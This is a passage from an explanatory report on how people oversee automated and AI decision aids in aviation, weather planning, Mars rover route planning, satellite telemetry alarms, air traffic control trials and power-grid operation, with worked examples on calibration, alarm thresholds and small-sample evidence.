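Under expected cost, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. This is reasonable for wasted milk or minutes of delay, since an organisation has many such losses and they average out. It is much harder to defend for the loss of an airliner, which no number of small savings can make up for. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. An obvious alternative is to set a limit on the chance of disaster, then choose the cheapest design that stays below it. Failure-rate targets for aircraft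 work roughly like this.

People who are content with expected cost still have to estimate p, and rare failures leave little data. If a system has run for 3,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours, because the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of hours. Judgement is a poor substitute for data, since Sheridan and Nadler report that people estimate proportions fairly well except near 0 and 1, and tend to regard chances of one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same. Weather forecasters are one of the few groups who are good at quantitative prediction. In the worked example where a miss costs 1,000, lowering p from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is enough to make the person the better choice.

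An average over time can also hide periods of weak protection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. Staff need costly practice to keep their skills. A better checker makes extra skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. If the checker is down 1% of the time and detection stays at its initial outage level until the checker is restored, average detection is 86.7% with the least informative checker and 98.5% with the most informative. The higher average does not show that nearly four in five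 errors get through while the most informative checker is down.

Gan and Gan therefore treat minimizing expected cost and guaranteeing a minimum level of detection during any outage as separate goals. In the illustration, guaranteeing at least 50% detection adds about 15% to the expected cost with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. Staff can also lower their threshold during an outage. If they accept false alarms in 20% of normal cases instead of 5%, initial detection with the best checker rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

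All these figures come from a model, and there is limited evidence that the same thing happens in practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was observational, the fall could reflect lost skill, changes in effort or changes in the mix of patients.

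### When person and machine miss the same cases

The formula for harm in the first section includes c, the share of the machine's errors that people catch. People's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to c, because the cases the machine gets wrong may be hard for people too. Suppose the person and the machine from the example both look at 1,000 real failures, and either can raise the alarm. The machine misses 20. If the person's misses are unrelated to the machine's, the person also misses a fifth of those 20, and 4 failures go undetected. If the fog or faulty sensor that caused the machine's misses makes the person miss nine in ten of them, 18 go undetected. The person's overall miss rate can be 20% in both cases, but the person catches 16 of the machine's 20 misses in the first case and only 2 in the second.

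Even when errors are unrelated, the gain from pairing a person with an aid is often small. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for a person using a yes-or-no aid. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the pair reaches about 1.3. If the aid has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds very little. Both results assume the person gives the aid exactly the right weight. A person who trusts it too much or too little can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone.

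Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, allowed for partly correlated errors. They found that the usual practice of setting an alarm's threshold so that the alarm performs best by itself does not give the best performance for alarm and operator together. Designers can improve this joint performance considerably by taking the operator's workload into account.

People and machines sometimes err together because they rely on the same bad information. In an Aero Peru crash that Sheridan and Nadler review, tape left on after maintenance covered air-pressure sensors that supply both the pilots' instruments and the automation. A better inspection before departure might have found the tape, but in flight the crew could not check the automation against instruments with the same fault.

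An aid's error can also lead the person using it to make one. Sheridan and Nadler describe an experiment in which air traffic controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. In one scenario, the aid did not flag a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. The controllers noticed the conflict very late or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than when they handled the same scenario without the aid.

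*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) found a similar pattern in a visual search task with a head-mounted display. When the automated cue was wrong, participants made errors in about 60% of trials if the cue was an icon, and in about 92% if it was an arrow or a small map. The paper attributes about half of the icon errors, and most of the arrow and map errors, to participants blindly following the cue.

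### Time and cost together

Errors in tasks with a short time window are not always serious. The table gives one task for each combination of time window and error severity, with the likely result of an error.

| | Low cost of an error | High cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Long time window** | Suggesting a route two hours ahead: some extra fuel and a later arrival | Calculating take-off speeds at the gate: an aircraft that runs off the end of the runway |
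| **Short time window** | Adding a little steering force to keep a car in its lane: a slight push that an attentive driver overrides | Telling pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft: a collision |

The usual view is most convincing when comparing the route suggestion with the collision warning, because the time available and the harm from an error both favour caution in the faster task. It gives less guidance on the other two cases. A wrong take-off speed may come from unhurried work at the gate and go unnoticed until the aircraft is moving fast, while some real-time functions do little harm when they fail. A task's place in the table can also change. A lane-keeping error does little harm only while the driver is attentive, and the Korean crew's navigation error would have done little harm if they had noticed it early.

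The table doesn't show whether anyone can check the advice. A pilot can recalculate the take-off speeds and compare them with the computer's, though both sets will be wrong if they are based on the same wrong weight. But a pilot with five seconds to follow a "climb" instruction has no comparable check.

It also omits whether developers can show in advance that the system will behave safely. A lane-keeping system with fixed gains and one with a neural network would fall in the same cell. But engineers would have to rely much more on testing for the neural network, and tests may include few of the rare situations in which a miss does the most harm.

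## Anticipating weather and planning traffic around it

Weather planning should be an easy case for the usual view. A dispatcher or traffic manager often has hours to decide, and most errors waste fuel and time but kill no one. Forecasters also find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, so they have the data on past errors that people estimating rare equipment failures lack.

### How a learned weather model makes a forecast

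Every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis. A forecasting centre produces it by correcting its latest short forecast with readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. The analysis gives temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at many heights for every cell of a global grid. Many AI models use cells a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 km at the equator, so the grid has just over a million cells.

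A physics-based model calculates the next state from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model uses a neural network instead. Developers train it on an archive of past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network receives one past state and predicts the state some hours later, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the archive. After enough repetitions, the network works as a function f that moves the weather forward by one step:

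x(k + 1) = f(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state of the whole atmosphere at step k. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input, so a three-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 12 steps.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) explains that learned models can produce a new forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. But most learned models still take their starting state from a physics-based system, so forecasting centres cannot simply switch the old system off.

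The way developers score a network in training affects what it forecasts. Suppose the noon temperature is equally likely to be 20 °C or 30 °C, depending on whether a cold front has arrived. A network that forecasts 30 °C has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50. If it forecasts 25 °C, the squared error is always 25. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network towards 25 °C, a temperature that will not occur. The same averaging makes forecasts understate the intensity of storms and heatwaves.

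### From an ensemble to a probability

Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. ECMWF slightly changes the starting state of each forecast in its physics-based ensemble so that the forecasts differ. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF's AI ensemble starts from the same altered states, on a coarser grid.

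An AI ensemble also needs a different training score, one that judges the members together. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an ensemble is

CRPS = (average distance of the members from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of members)

Lower scores are better. In the cold-front example, two members that both forecast 25 °C score 5 − 0 = 5 whichever outcome occurs. If one member forecasts 20 °C and the other 30 °C, the score is 5 − 5 = 0. Subtracting the second term lowers the score when the ensemble includes both possibilities, so training does not push the network to average them.

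The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members that forecast the event. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) AI ensemble has 31 members. If 12 of them show a storm across a route, the estimated chance of a storm there is 12/31, or 39%. The lowest nonzero chance this ensemble can give is 1/31, or about 3%.

A planner can take a forecast probability at face value only if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Physics-based ensembles are often poorly calibrated near the ground because their member forecasts are too similar.

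### Skill in daily use

ECMWF and NOAA now both run learned weather models every day alongside their physics-based ones. ECMWF's AI ensemble became operational on 1 July 2025 (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the centre's single-forecast AI model gains 12 to 24 hours over the physics-based model in the medium range. This means its six-day forecast is roughly as accurate as the physics-based model's forecast for five or five and a half days ahead.

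NOAA introduced three weather forecasting systems in December 2025. The first makes a single forecast, using a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast further trained on NOAA data. The second is a 31-member AI ensemble. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours while using 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. The third combines the AI and physics-based ensembles into one with 62 members. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that this hybrid consistently outperforms both ensembles, which suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors.

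These are the agencies' own results, and they describe average skill. NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, has claimed better accuracy for large-scale weather and tropical storm tracks. However, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI models persistently underestimated the intensity and peak winds of cyclones.

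### Weather beyond the training data

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast with leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" set by the training data.

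Three papers from October 2026 complicate this result. In one, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared single forecasts from three AI models with the same physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, while the physics-based model mostly erred by forecasting records that did not happen. The ranking depended on the score. The physics-based model tended to rank higher when the comparison included only cases in which a record occurred, because such a comparison ignores false alarms. A forecaster could do well on it by predicting a record every day.

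Wessel and colleagues tested ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. The ratio for the better AI ensemble was 0.97, which is almost perfect calibration.

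This advantage is less certain than it appears, because weather datasets differ on which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when checked against the second reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the first. The AI ensembles also did better when checked against weather-station readings, though about half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

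Wind matters more than heat to most flights, but the evidence for AI forecasts of wind is weaker. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather records broken by increasingly large margins. The AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with the margin for heat, but for wind it shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

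Physics-based models are therefore no longer generally better at forecasting unprecedented heat, at least when the AI forecast is an ensemble. It is still unclear whether they are better for the weather that most disrupts air traffic, because none of these tests measured whether a model put a line of thunderstorms in the right place. Grid cells 28 km wide are also too coarse to show the gaps between storms that aircraft fly through.

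### When a forecast justifies a reroute

A planner has to turn a probability into a decision. The standard method is the cost-loss rule. If acting costs C and avoids a loss of L, and the forecast probability of the bad weather is p, then doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. The planner should act when this is more than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reroute costs 5,000 in fuel and time, and flying into a blocked route costs 50,000 in diversions, missed connections and crew changes. Rerouting is worthwhile when the chance of storms blocking the route is above 5,000 / 50,000, or 10%. At a 30% chance, staying on the route has an expected loss of 15,000, so the planner should reroute. At 4%, the expected loss is only 2,000, so the flight should keep its route.

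The rule is the alarm threshold from the previous section in another form. A false alarm costs 5,000, while a miss costs 45,000 more than rerouting would have, nine times as much. Some scores for forecasts of extremes weight these errors in nearly the opposite way. One that Biegert and colleagues examined penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so the forecast it ranks first may not be the best for this planner.

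A badly calibrated forecast can lead to a bad decision even when it contains useful information. Suppose storms block the route on 8% of days. The risk is 32% on one day in five and 2% on the other four. The table shows the results for a planner who applies the 10% threshold to four different forecasts.

| Forecast | What the planner does | Average cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 8% every day (the long-run average) | Never reroutes | 4,000 |
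| 32% on risky days, 2% on others (calibrated) | Reroutes on risky days | 1,800 |
| 8% on risky days, 2% on others (too low) | Never reroutes | 4,000 |
| 32% on risky days, 12% on others (too high) | Always reroutes | 5,000 |

The calibrated forecast cuts the cost by more than half. The forecast that is too low separates risky days from safe ones just as well, but it doesn't reduce the cost because it never crosses the threshold. The forecast that is too high is worse than having no daily forecast.

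The first row also shows that calibration is not enough, because a forecast of 8% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help the planner tell one day from another.

A planner who keeps records can correct the third forecast. If the records show that storms follow an "8%" forecast about a third of the time, the planner can treat later "8%" forecasts as 32%. Forecasting centres make similar statistical corrections, but these can overshoot. The physics-based ensemble underforecast heat records before Wessel and colleagues corrected it and overforecast them afterwards, with records occurring only 0.72 times as often as forecast.

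The simple rule assumes that the planner must decide now, but with hours to spare, waiting may be better. Suppose rerouting costs 5,000 now and 7,000 later, when the planner will know whether the storm has formed. If the risk of a storm is 30%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 7,000 = 2,100, which is less than the cost of rerouting now. Much of the value of a long time window comes from being able to wait, and that value disappears if the later reroute becomes unavailable, for example because other flights have filled the alternative route.

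### SMART, from Washington to the whole country

Traffic managers have to route many flights around storms at once, and the decision for one flight affects the others. Sending fifty flights through a gap that could easily take one creates a new queue, and a single forecast error can put all fifty in the wrong place.

The FAA now has an AI tool for this work, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, built it. SMART covers the traffic of all airlines, whereas a Flyways user plans for one. The FAA began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main airports around Washington.

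SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed what the airspace can handle and recommends changes to schedules and routes. The FAA describes SMART's planning range as "hours, days and even weeks ahead" in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The first planned use was to reschedule flights that bad weather had cancelled, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

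Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that officials had earlier hoped to predict conditions up to six months in advance. Airline schedules may be known that far ahead, but beyond about two weeks a weather forecast can offer little more than the seasonal average, like the 8% in the first row of the table. At that range, SMART can show that too many flights are due at the same airport at the same time, but it can't predict which afternoon a storm will close the airport.

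Several groups of people handle SMART's advice before it affects a flight. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act. Controllers still keep aircraft apart without instructions from SMART. SMART remains within the decision-aid range of the ten-level scale.

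#### Objections and replies

On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman whose district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it, saying the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he complained that controllers had not been consulted on its design or trained to use it. The controllers' union also told NPR, in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers.

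The main reply is that people make every decision. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision," and he stresses that the users are traffic managers, not the controllers who separate aircraft. This addresses the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but not Beyer's point about training, because people can reject bad advice only if they know when to doubt it. A later section covers how often people reject bad advice.

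In October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. One of their concerns was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", and the FAA describes its method as predictive. If that is accurate, the invented statements typical of language models are probably not the main risk. But a predictive model can still be badly calibrated, and its users would not notice anything wrong with a forecast of 8% that should have been 32%.

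Another group of more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART until the agency answered questions about safety testing and training. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that they also asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. The severe weather question is especially apt because managers need the tool most on days that are rare in its data.

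On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that manage en route traffic in the United States. It had planned a 90-day evaluation, but the announcement came 50 days after the launch. Ryan (2026) points out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying time in total. An average over completed reroutes cannot show how often SMART was wrong, what managers did with the advice they rejected, or whether other flights lost time. A better test would record every recommendation with its forecast probability, the manager's decision and the outcome. The FAA could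 then check both the tool's calibration and the managers' judgement.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, calling SMART "largely untested" and saying they had received no substantive evidence that the FAA validated it before the expansion, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. They asked for answers by 30 November, and the FAA said it would respond to them directly.

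SMART's division of roles fits the usual view well. Managers have time to check its advice, and a poor recommendation is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. The indirect risk is that a bad plan could overload a controller by sending too many aircraft into their airspace. The critics' better argument is that the FAA has shown that people can reject SMART's recommendations but has not published evidence of how often those recommendations should be rejected.

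### Wind shear on final approach

Wind shear can leave a crew only seconds to react. The most dangerous kind comes from a microburst, a column of air that sinks out of a storm and spreads out when it hits the ground. An aircraft that crosses one on approach first meets a headwind, which lifts it, then sinking air, and then a tailwind, which reduces its airspeed when it is low and slow. In 1985 a microburst brought down a Delta Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 on its approach to Dallas/Fort Worth, killing more than 130 people.

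Engineers measure the danger with a number called the F-factor:

F = (rate at which the tailwind increases) / g − w / V

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, w the upward speed of the air (negative when it sinks) and V the aircraft's airspeed. An F of 0.1 cancels a climb gradient of about 10%. Suppose the wind changes from a 10 m/s headwind to a 10 m/s tailwind in 20 seconds, while the air sinks at 3.5 m/s and the aircraft flies at 70 m/s. The first term is about 0.10, the second adds 0.05, and F is 0.15. An aircraft that could climb at a gradient of 10% on full power would descend at 5% instead.

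Some onboard systems calculate the hazard from wind shear using the aircraft's own motion, so they can warn the crew only once the aircraft is in the shear. Others use radar to measure how raindrops ahead are moving. If the radar detects shear 2.5 km away and the aircraft covers 65 metres a second, the crew has at most 38 seconds of warning, less the time the system needs to confirm the detection. Crews train to respond at once by applying full power and climbing, without first comparing the warning with other evidence as a dispatcher could.

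The cost-loss rule gives a very different threshold here. If abandoning an approach costs 5,000 and an accident costs 500 million (both figures are invented), the crew should act at any risk above 0.001%. A 31-member ensemble cannot represent a probability that small, and a detector set to that threshold could produce enough false alarms to cause the cry-wolf effect. Designers therefore have to accept a higher threshold and some missed hazards.

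The learned models that do well on tomorrow's weather are no use for finding microbursts. A microburst is usually a few kilometres across and lasts for minutes, too small and brief for a model with 28 km grid cells and six-hour time steps to capture. Developers could train a network to find microbursts in radar data, but the usual caution about learned components in real-time work would apply. "Weather" is therefore too broad a category for deciding where AI needs more caution.

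Slower decisions made before departure can make the crew's fast decisions in flight easier. For example, a dispatcher who sees a high chance of afternoon thunderstorms at the destination can order extra fuel so that the crew can abandon the approach and wait for the storm to pass.

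## Mission control and other control rooms

Mission controllers plan what a spacecraft should do next, send it commands, and check its telemetry, the measurements it radios back. If a reading looks wrong, they diagnose the fault and plan again. AI now helps mainly with planning and checking telemetry. In the cases below, people still diagnose faults and decide which commands to send.

Mission control planning seems to fit the usual view well, because planners often have hours and can test many of their plans on a computer first. Other control rooms have only some of these advantages, and the differences help to explain when a human check works.

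### The first rover drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Claude, a language model that also accepts images. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, ran the demonstration with Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world planned by AI.

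Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover directly, because radio signals take too long to arrive. At the time of the drives, Mars was about 362 million km away and a signal took about 20 minutes each way. During the second drive, which lasted two and a half hours, the rover would have travelled about 65 metres between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving an order to stop, even if someone on Earth had replied at once. For 28 years, human planners have therefore drawn each route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. This is supervisory control in its original sense, with a signal delay like the one that troubled the operators of underwater robots.

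Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds detail to JPL's account. Together they describe these steps:

1. The engineers gave the model data and experience from their years of driving the rover.
2. The model analysed pictures from a camera in orbit around Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features.
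3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints, went over the result and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised language for Mars rovers.
4. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions and hazards along the way.
5. The engineers reviewed the route and changed parts of it.
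6. They sent the commands to Mars through NASA's network of large radio antennas.

Anthropic reports that the reviewers made only minor changes. In one, the rover's drivers divided the route more finely through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's own cameras, which the model did not have, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with its not having the rover's images.

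If Anthropic's account is right, the reviewers were useful partly because they had better information than the model. With only the orbital images, they might have missed the same ripples. The simulation could not have made up for the missing information, because a virtual rover encounters only the hazards in its terrain data.

Fast hazard avoidance stayed on the rover, where the AutoNav software steers around obstacles between waypoints. AutoNav has only the rover's view of the terrain and can't plan far ahead. A route planned from orbit can keep the rover out of a boulder field, and AutoNav can then avoid a single rock that the route did not allow for. A bad route can still do harm despite both safeguards. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Planning a rover drive is like calculating take-off speeds at the gate, because there is no time pressure but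 an error can still be impossible to undo.

Two successful drives are very weak evidence of how often such plans fail. Even if 78% of reviewed plans led to trouble, two in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. The true failure rate is surely much lower, but the drives can't establish that. People had also corrected the plans before the drives, so the results don't show what would have happened without the review.

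Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, letting them fit in more drives. It also lists less time spent on training as a benefit. More drives and less training could weaken the review, because planners would have more routes to check and, like the staff in Gan and Gan's model, less practice.

### Alarms from spacecraft telemetry

A spacecraft can have thousands of telemetry channels, far too many for people to watch. Many control rooms rely on alarms with fixed limits, such as one that sounds when a battery gets hotter than 40 °C. That alarm would not sound at 35 °C, even if the heater was off and the battery should have been at 20 °C. A learned detector could flag the mismatch between the battery's temperature and the heater's state.

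Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, tested five detectors on recordings from two European Space Agency missions. Three were neural networks trained on telemetry in which people had labelled past anomalies. The other two used statistics to find unusual readings and needed no labels. The most successful, a graph attention network, links channels whose readings tend to change together and learns how much weight to give each linked channel when detecting anomalies.

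The paper reports recall, the share of real anomalies that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The table converts these into approximate numbers per 100 real anomalies, for the mission with the longer record and with all channels included. The graph attention network has a recall of 62.7% and a precision of 83.2%. For every 100 real anomalies, it finds about 63 and raises about 75 alarms (62.7 / 0.832), about 13 of them false.

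| Detector | Anomalies found | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 63 | 37 | 13 |
| Multiscale convolutional network | 53 | 47 | 33 |
| ECOD (statistical, no labels) | 43 | 57 | about 520 |
| Elliptic Envelope (statistical, no labels) | 46 | 54 | about 6,600 |

These numbers are rough because the paper contains some errors. Its results for the fifth detector, which is left out here, are identical for two different missions, and some of its scores for the statistical detectors don't match its own formulas. But the differences between the detectors are too large to be caused by such errors.

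The statistical detectors raise false alarms partly because of how the researchers set the threshold. They chose a level that only one in a thousand readings exceeded in an earlier part of the recording. There is a reading every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, so about nine a day would exceed the threshold even if nothing was wrong.

Precision can also make a detector look better than it is, because it doesn't count the anomalies the detector misses. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the graph attention network only six channels, 84% of its alarms were still real, but it missed almost 99% of the anomalies.

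The usual score for these detectors, F0.5, gives precision more weight than recall. The *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024), which supplied the recordings, likewise gives top priority to avoiding false alarms. Although a missed fault can destroy a spacecraft and a false alarm wastes only some engineers' time, this priority can make sense if the detector works alongside the existing alarms. A miss then leaves controllers no worse off than before, whereas too many false alarms could cause the cry-wolf effect. This reasoning fails if controllers start to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, since even the best detector in the table missed more than a third of the anomalies.

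The scores also give little information about how much time an alarm leaves controllers to act. Nguyen and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it overlaps with the anomaly at all, so an alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour fault counts as much as one in the first minute. They also used recordings, so the results can't show how controllers would have responded. The next section describes an experiment on how people respond to alarms.

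### DLR's digital air traffic controller

In most upper-airspace sectors in Europe, two air traffic controllers work together. The radar controller instructs the pilots, and the planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Controllers are in short supply, so the German Aerospace Center (DLR) investigated whether one person could manage a sector with a digital partner. This research was part of the LOKI project, which ran from April 2022 to March 2026 (Bruder, 2024, *LOKI*). Its partners included the German and Austrian air navigation services, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the international controllers' federation.

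The digital partner is called DIRC, short for Digital Interactive Reliable Controller. According to *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design*, its tasks include finding and resolving conflicts between aircraft and coordinating handovers to other sectors. DIRC can carry out some tasks by itself, and it divides the work with the human controller as the situation changes. This makes it more than a decision aid like the FAA's SMART, which only recommends changes to traffic plans.

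DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulation than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* says the European controllers who took part handled this load "safely and efficiently". Neither account gives the number of participants, the errors that occurred or DIRC's share of the work. The 25% figure is the best result, so it doesn't show what a typical team could manage.

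An earlier DLR experiment shows more clearly how such tests work, although it used a set of support tools instead of DIRC. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which tested seven controllers from Germany and Austria in autumn 2023. They had about nine years' experience on average. Each handled simulated traffic in a sector over north-west Germany, both in a normal pair and alone with six tools, at 40% and at 80% of the sector's declared capacity. One tool highlighted conflicts expected within five minutes, another proposed new conflict-free flight paths on request, and a third automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they created no conflict.

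The researchers counted cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and compared workload, flight distance and fuel use. They found no negative effect from working alone with the tools at 80% of capacity. They had chosen 80% because they assumed it would feel like full traffic to controllers who did not know the sector. The later test at 125% had more than one and a half times the highest traffic load in this one.

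Seven controllers each worked alone for 47 minutes at the higher load, which gives about five and a half hours of evidence. By the rule used earlier for rare failures, even no breaches of the separation rules in that time would be compatible with a true rate of about one every two hours. The simulation also assumed that every aircraft could receive instructions as text messages and that pilots answered these about as fast as they answer by voice. Hunger and colleagues recommend further tests outside normal conditions.

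Small samples are common in this kind of research because trained controllers are scarce and simulations are expensive. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) describes a similar European trial, held in Madrid in March 2025 with only four controllers. A yellow circle on the display marked each flight the AI was handling, to avoid confusion over who was in charge of which aircraft.

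Replacing one of the two controllers with a digital partner also removes a human check. Hunger and colleagues acknowledge that a person working alone has no colleague to notice a critical situation, and that a lone controller's workload contributed to the mid-air collision at Überlingen in Germany. The digital partner might detect some of the problems a colleague would notice, but the person must also watch for its errors.

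### Planning for a congested power grid

Power-grid operators often face decisions as serious as an air traffic controller's, but they can test more of them beforehand. One of their main problems is congestion, when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Too much current heats the line, and an automatic switch eventually disconnects it. The power then flows through other lines and may overload them too. In the worst case, the failures spread until much of the grid loses power.

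Operators can reduce the load on a power line by changing how much each power station produces, limiting consumption or using batteries. They can also switch connections within substations so that the power takes different paths. Switching is cheap, but there are many possible combinations. A hypothetical grid with 200 possible switching actions has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. The grid must usually also keep working after losing any single line or other component. If it has 500 such components, a full check of each plan takes another 500 simulations.

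Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that operators now mostly search for remedies by hand. An operator thinks of a remedy from experience, simulates it, and tries another if it fails. AI can speed up this search, with simulation still used to check the remedies it finds.

GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, is used in a working control room to look for congestion within the next 24 hours. It offers several switching plans that differ in how well they protect the grid and how complicated they are. The control room operator compares the plans and carries out one of them. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool has shown that even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%.

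Offering several plans may be safer than recommending one, because the operator has to compare them before acting. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this reduces both blind trust and unjustified distrust. They also want operators to be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. But they note that GridOptions still lacks measures of how uncertain and how reliable its plans are. Without these, an operator can see that one plan is simpler than another but not which is more likely to fail if the wind forecast is wrong.

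In an emergency, operators have much less time to compare plans. Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment when an action can start and still work:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

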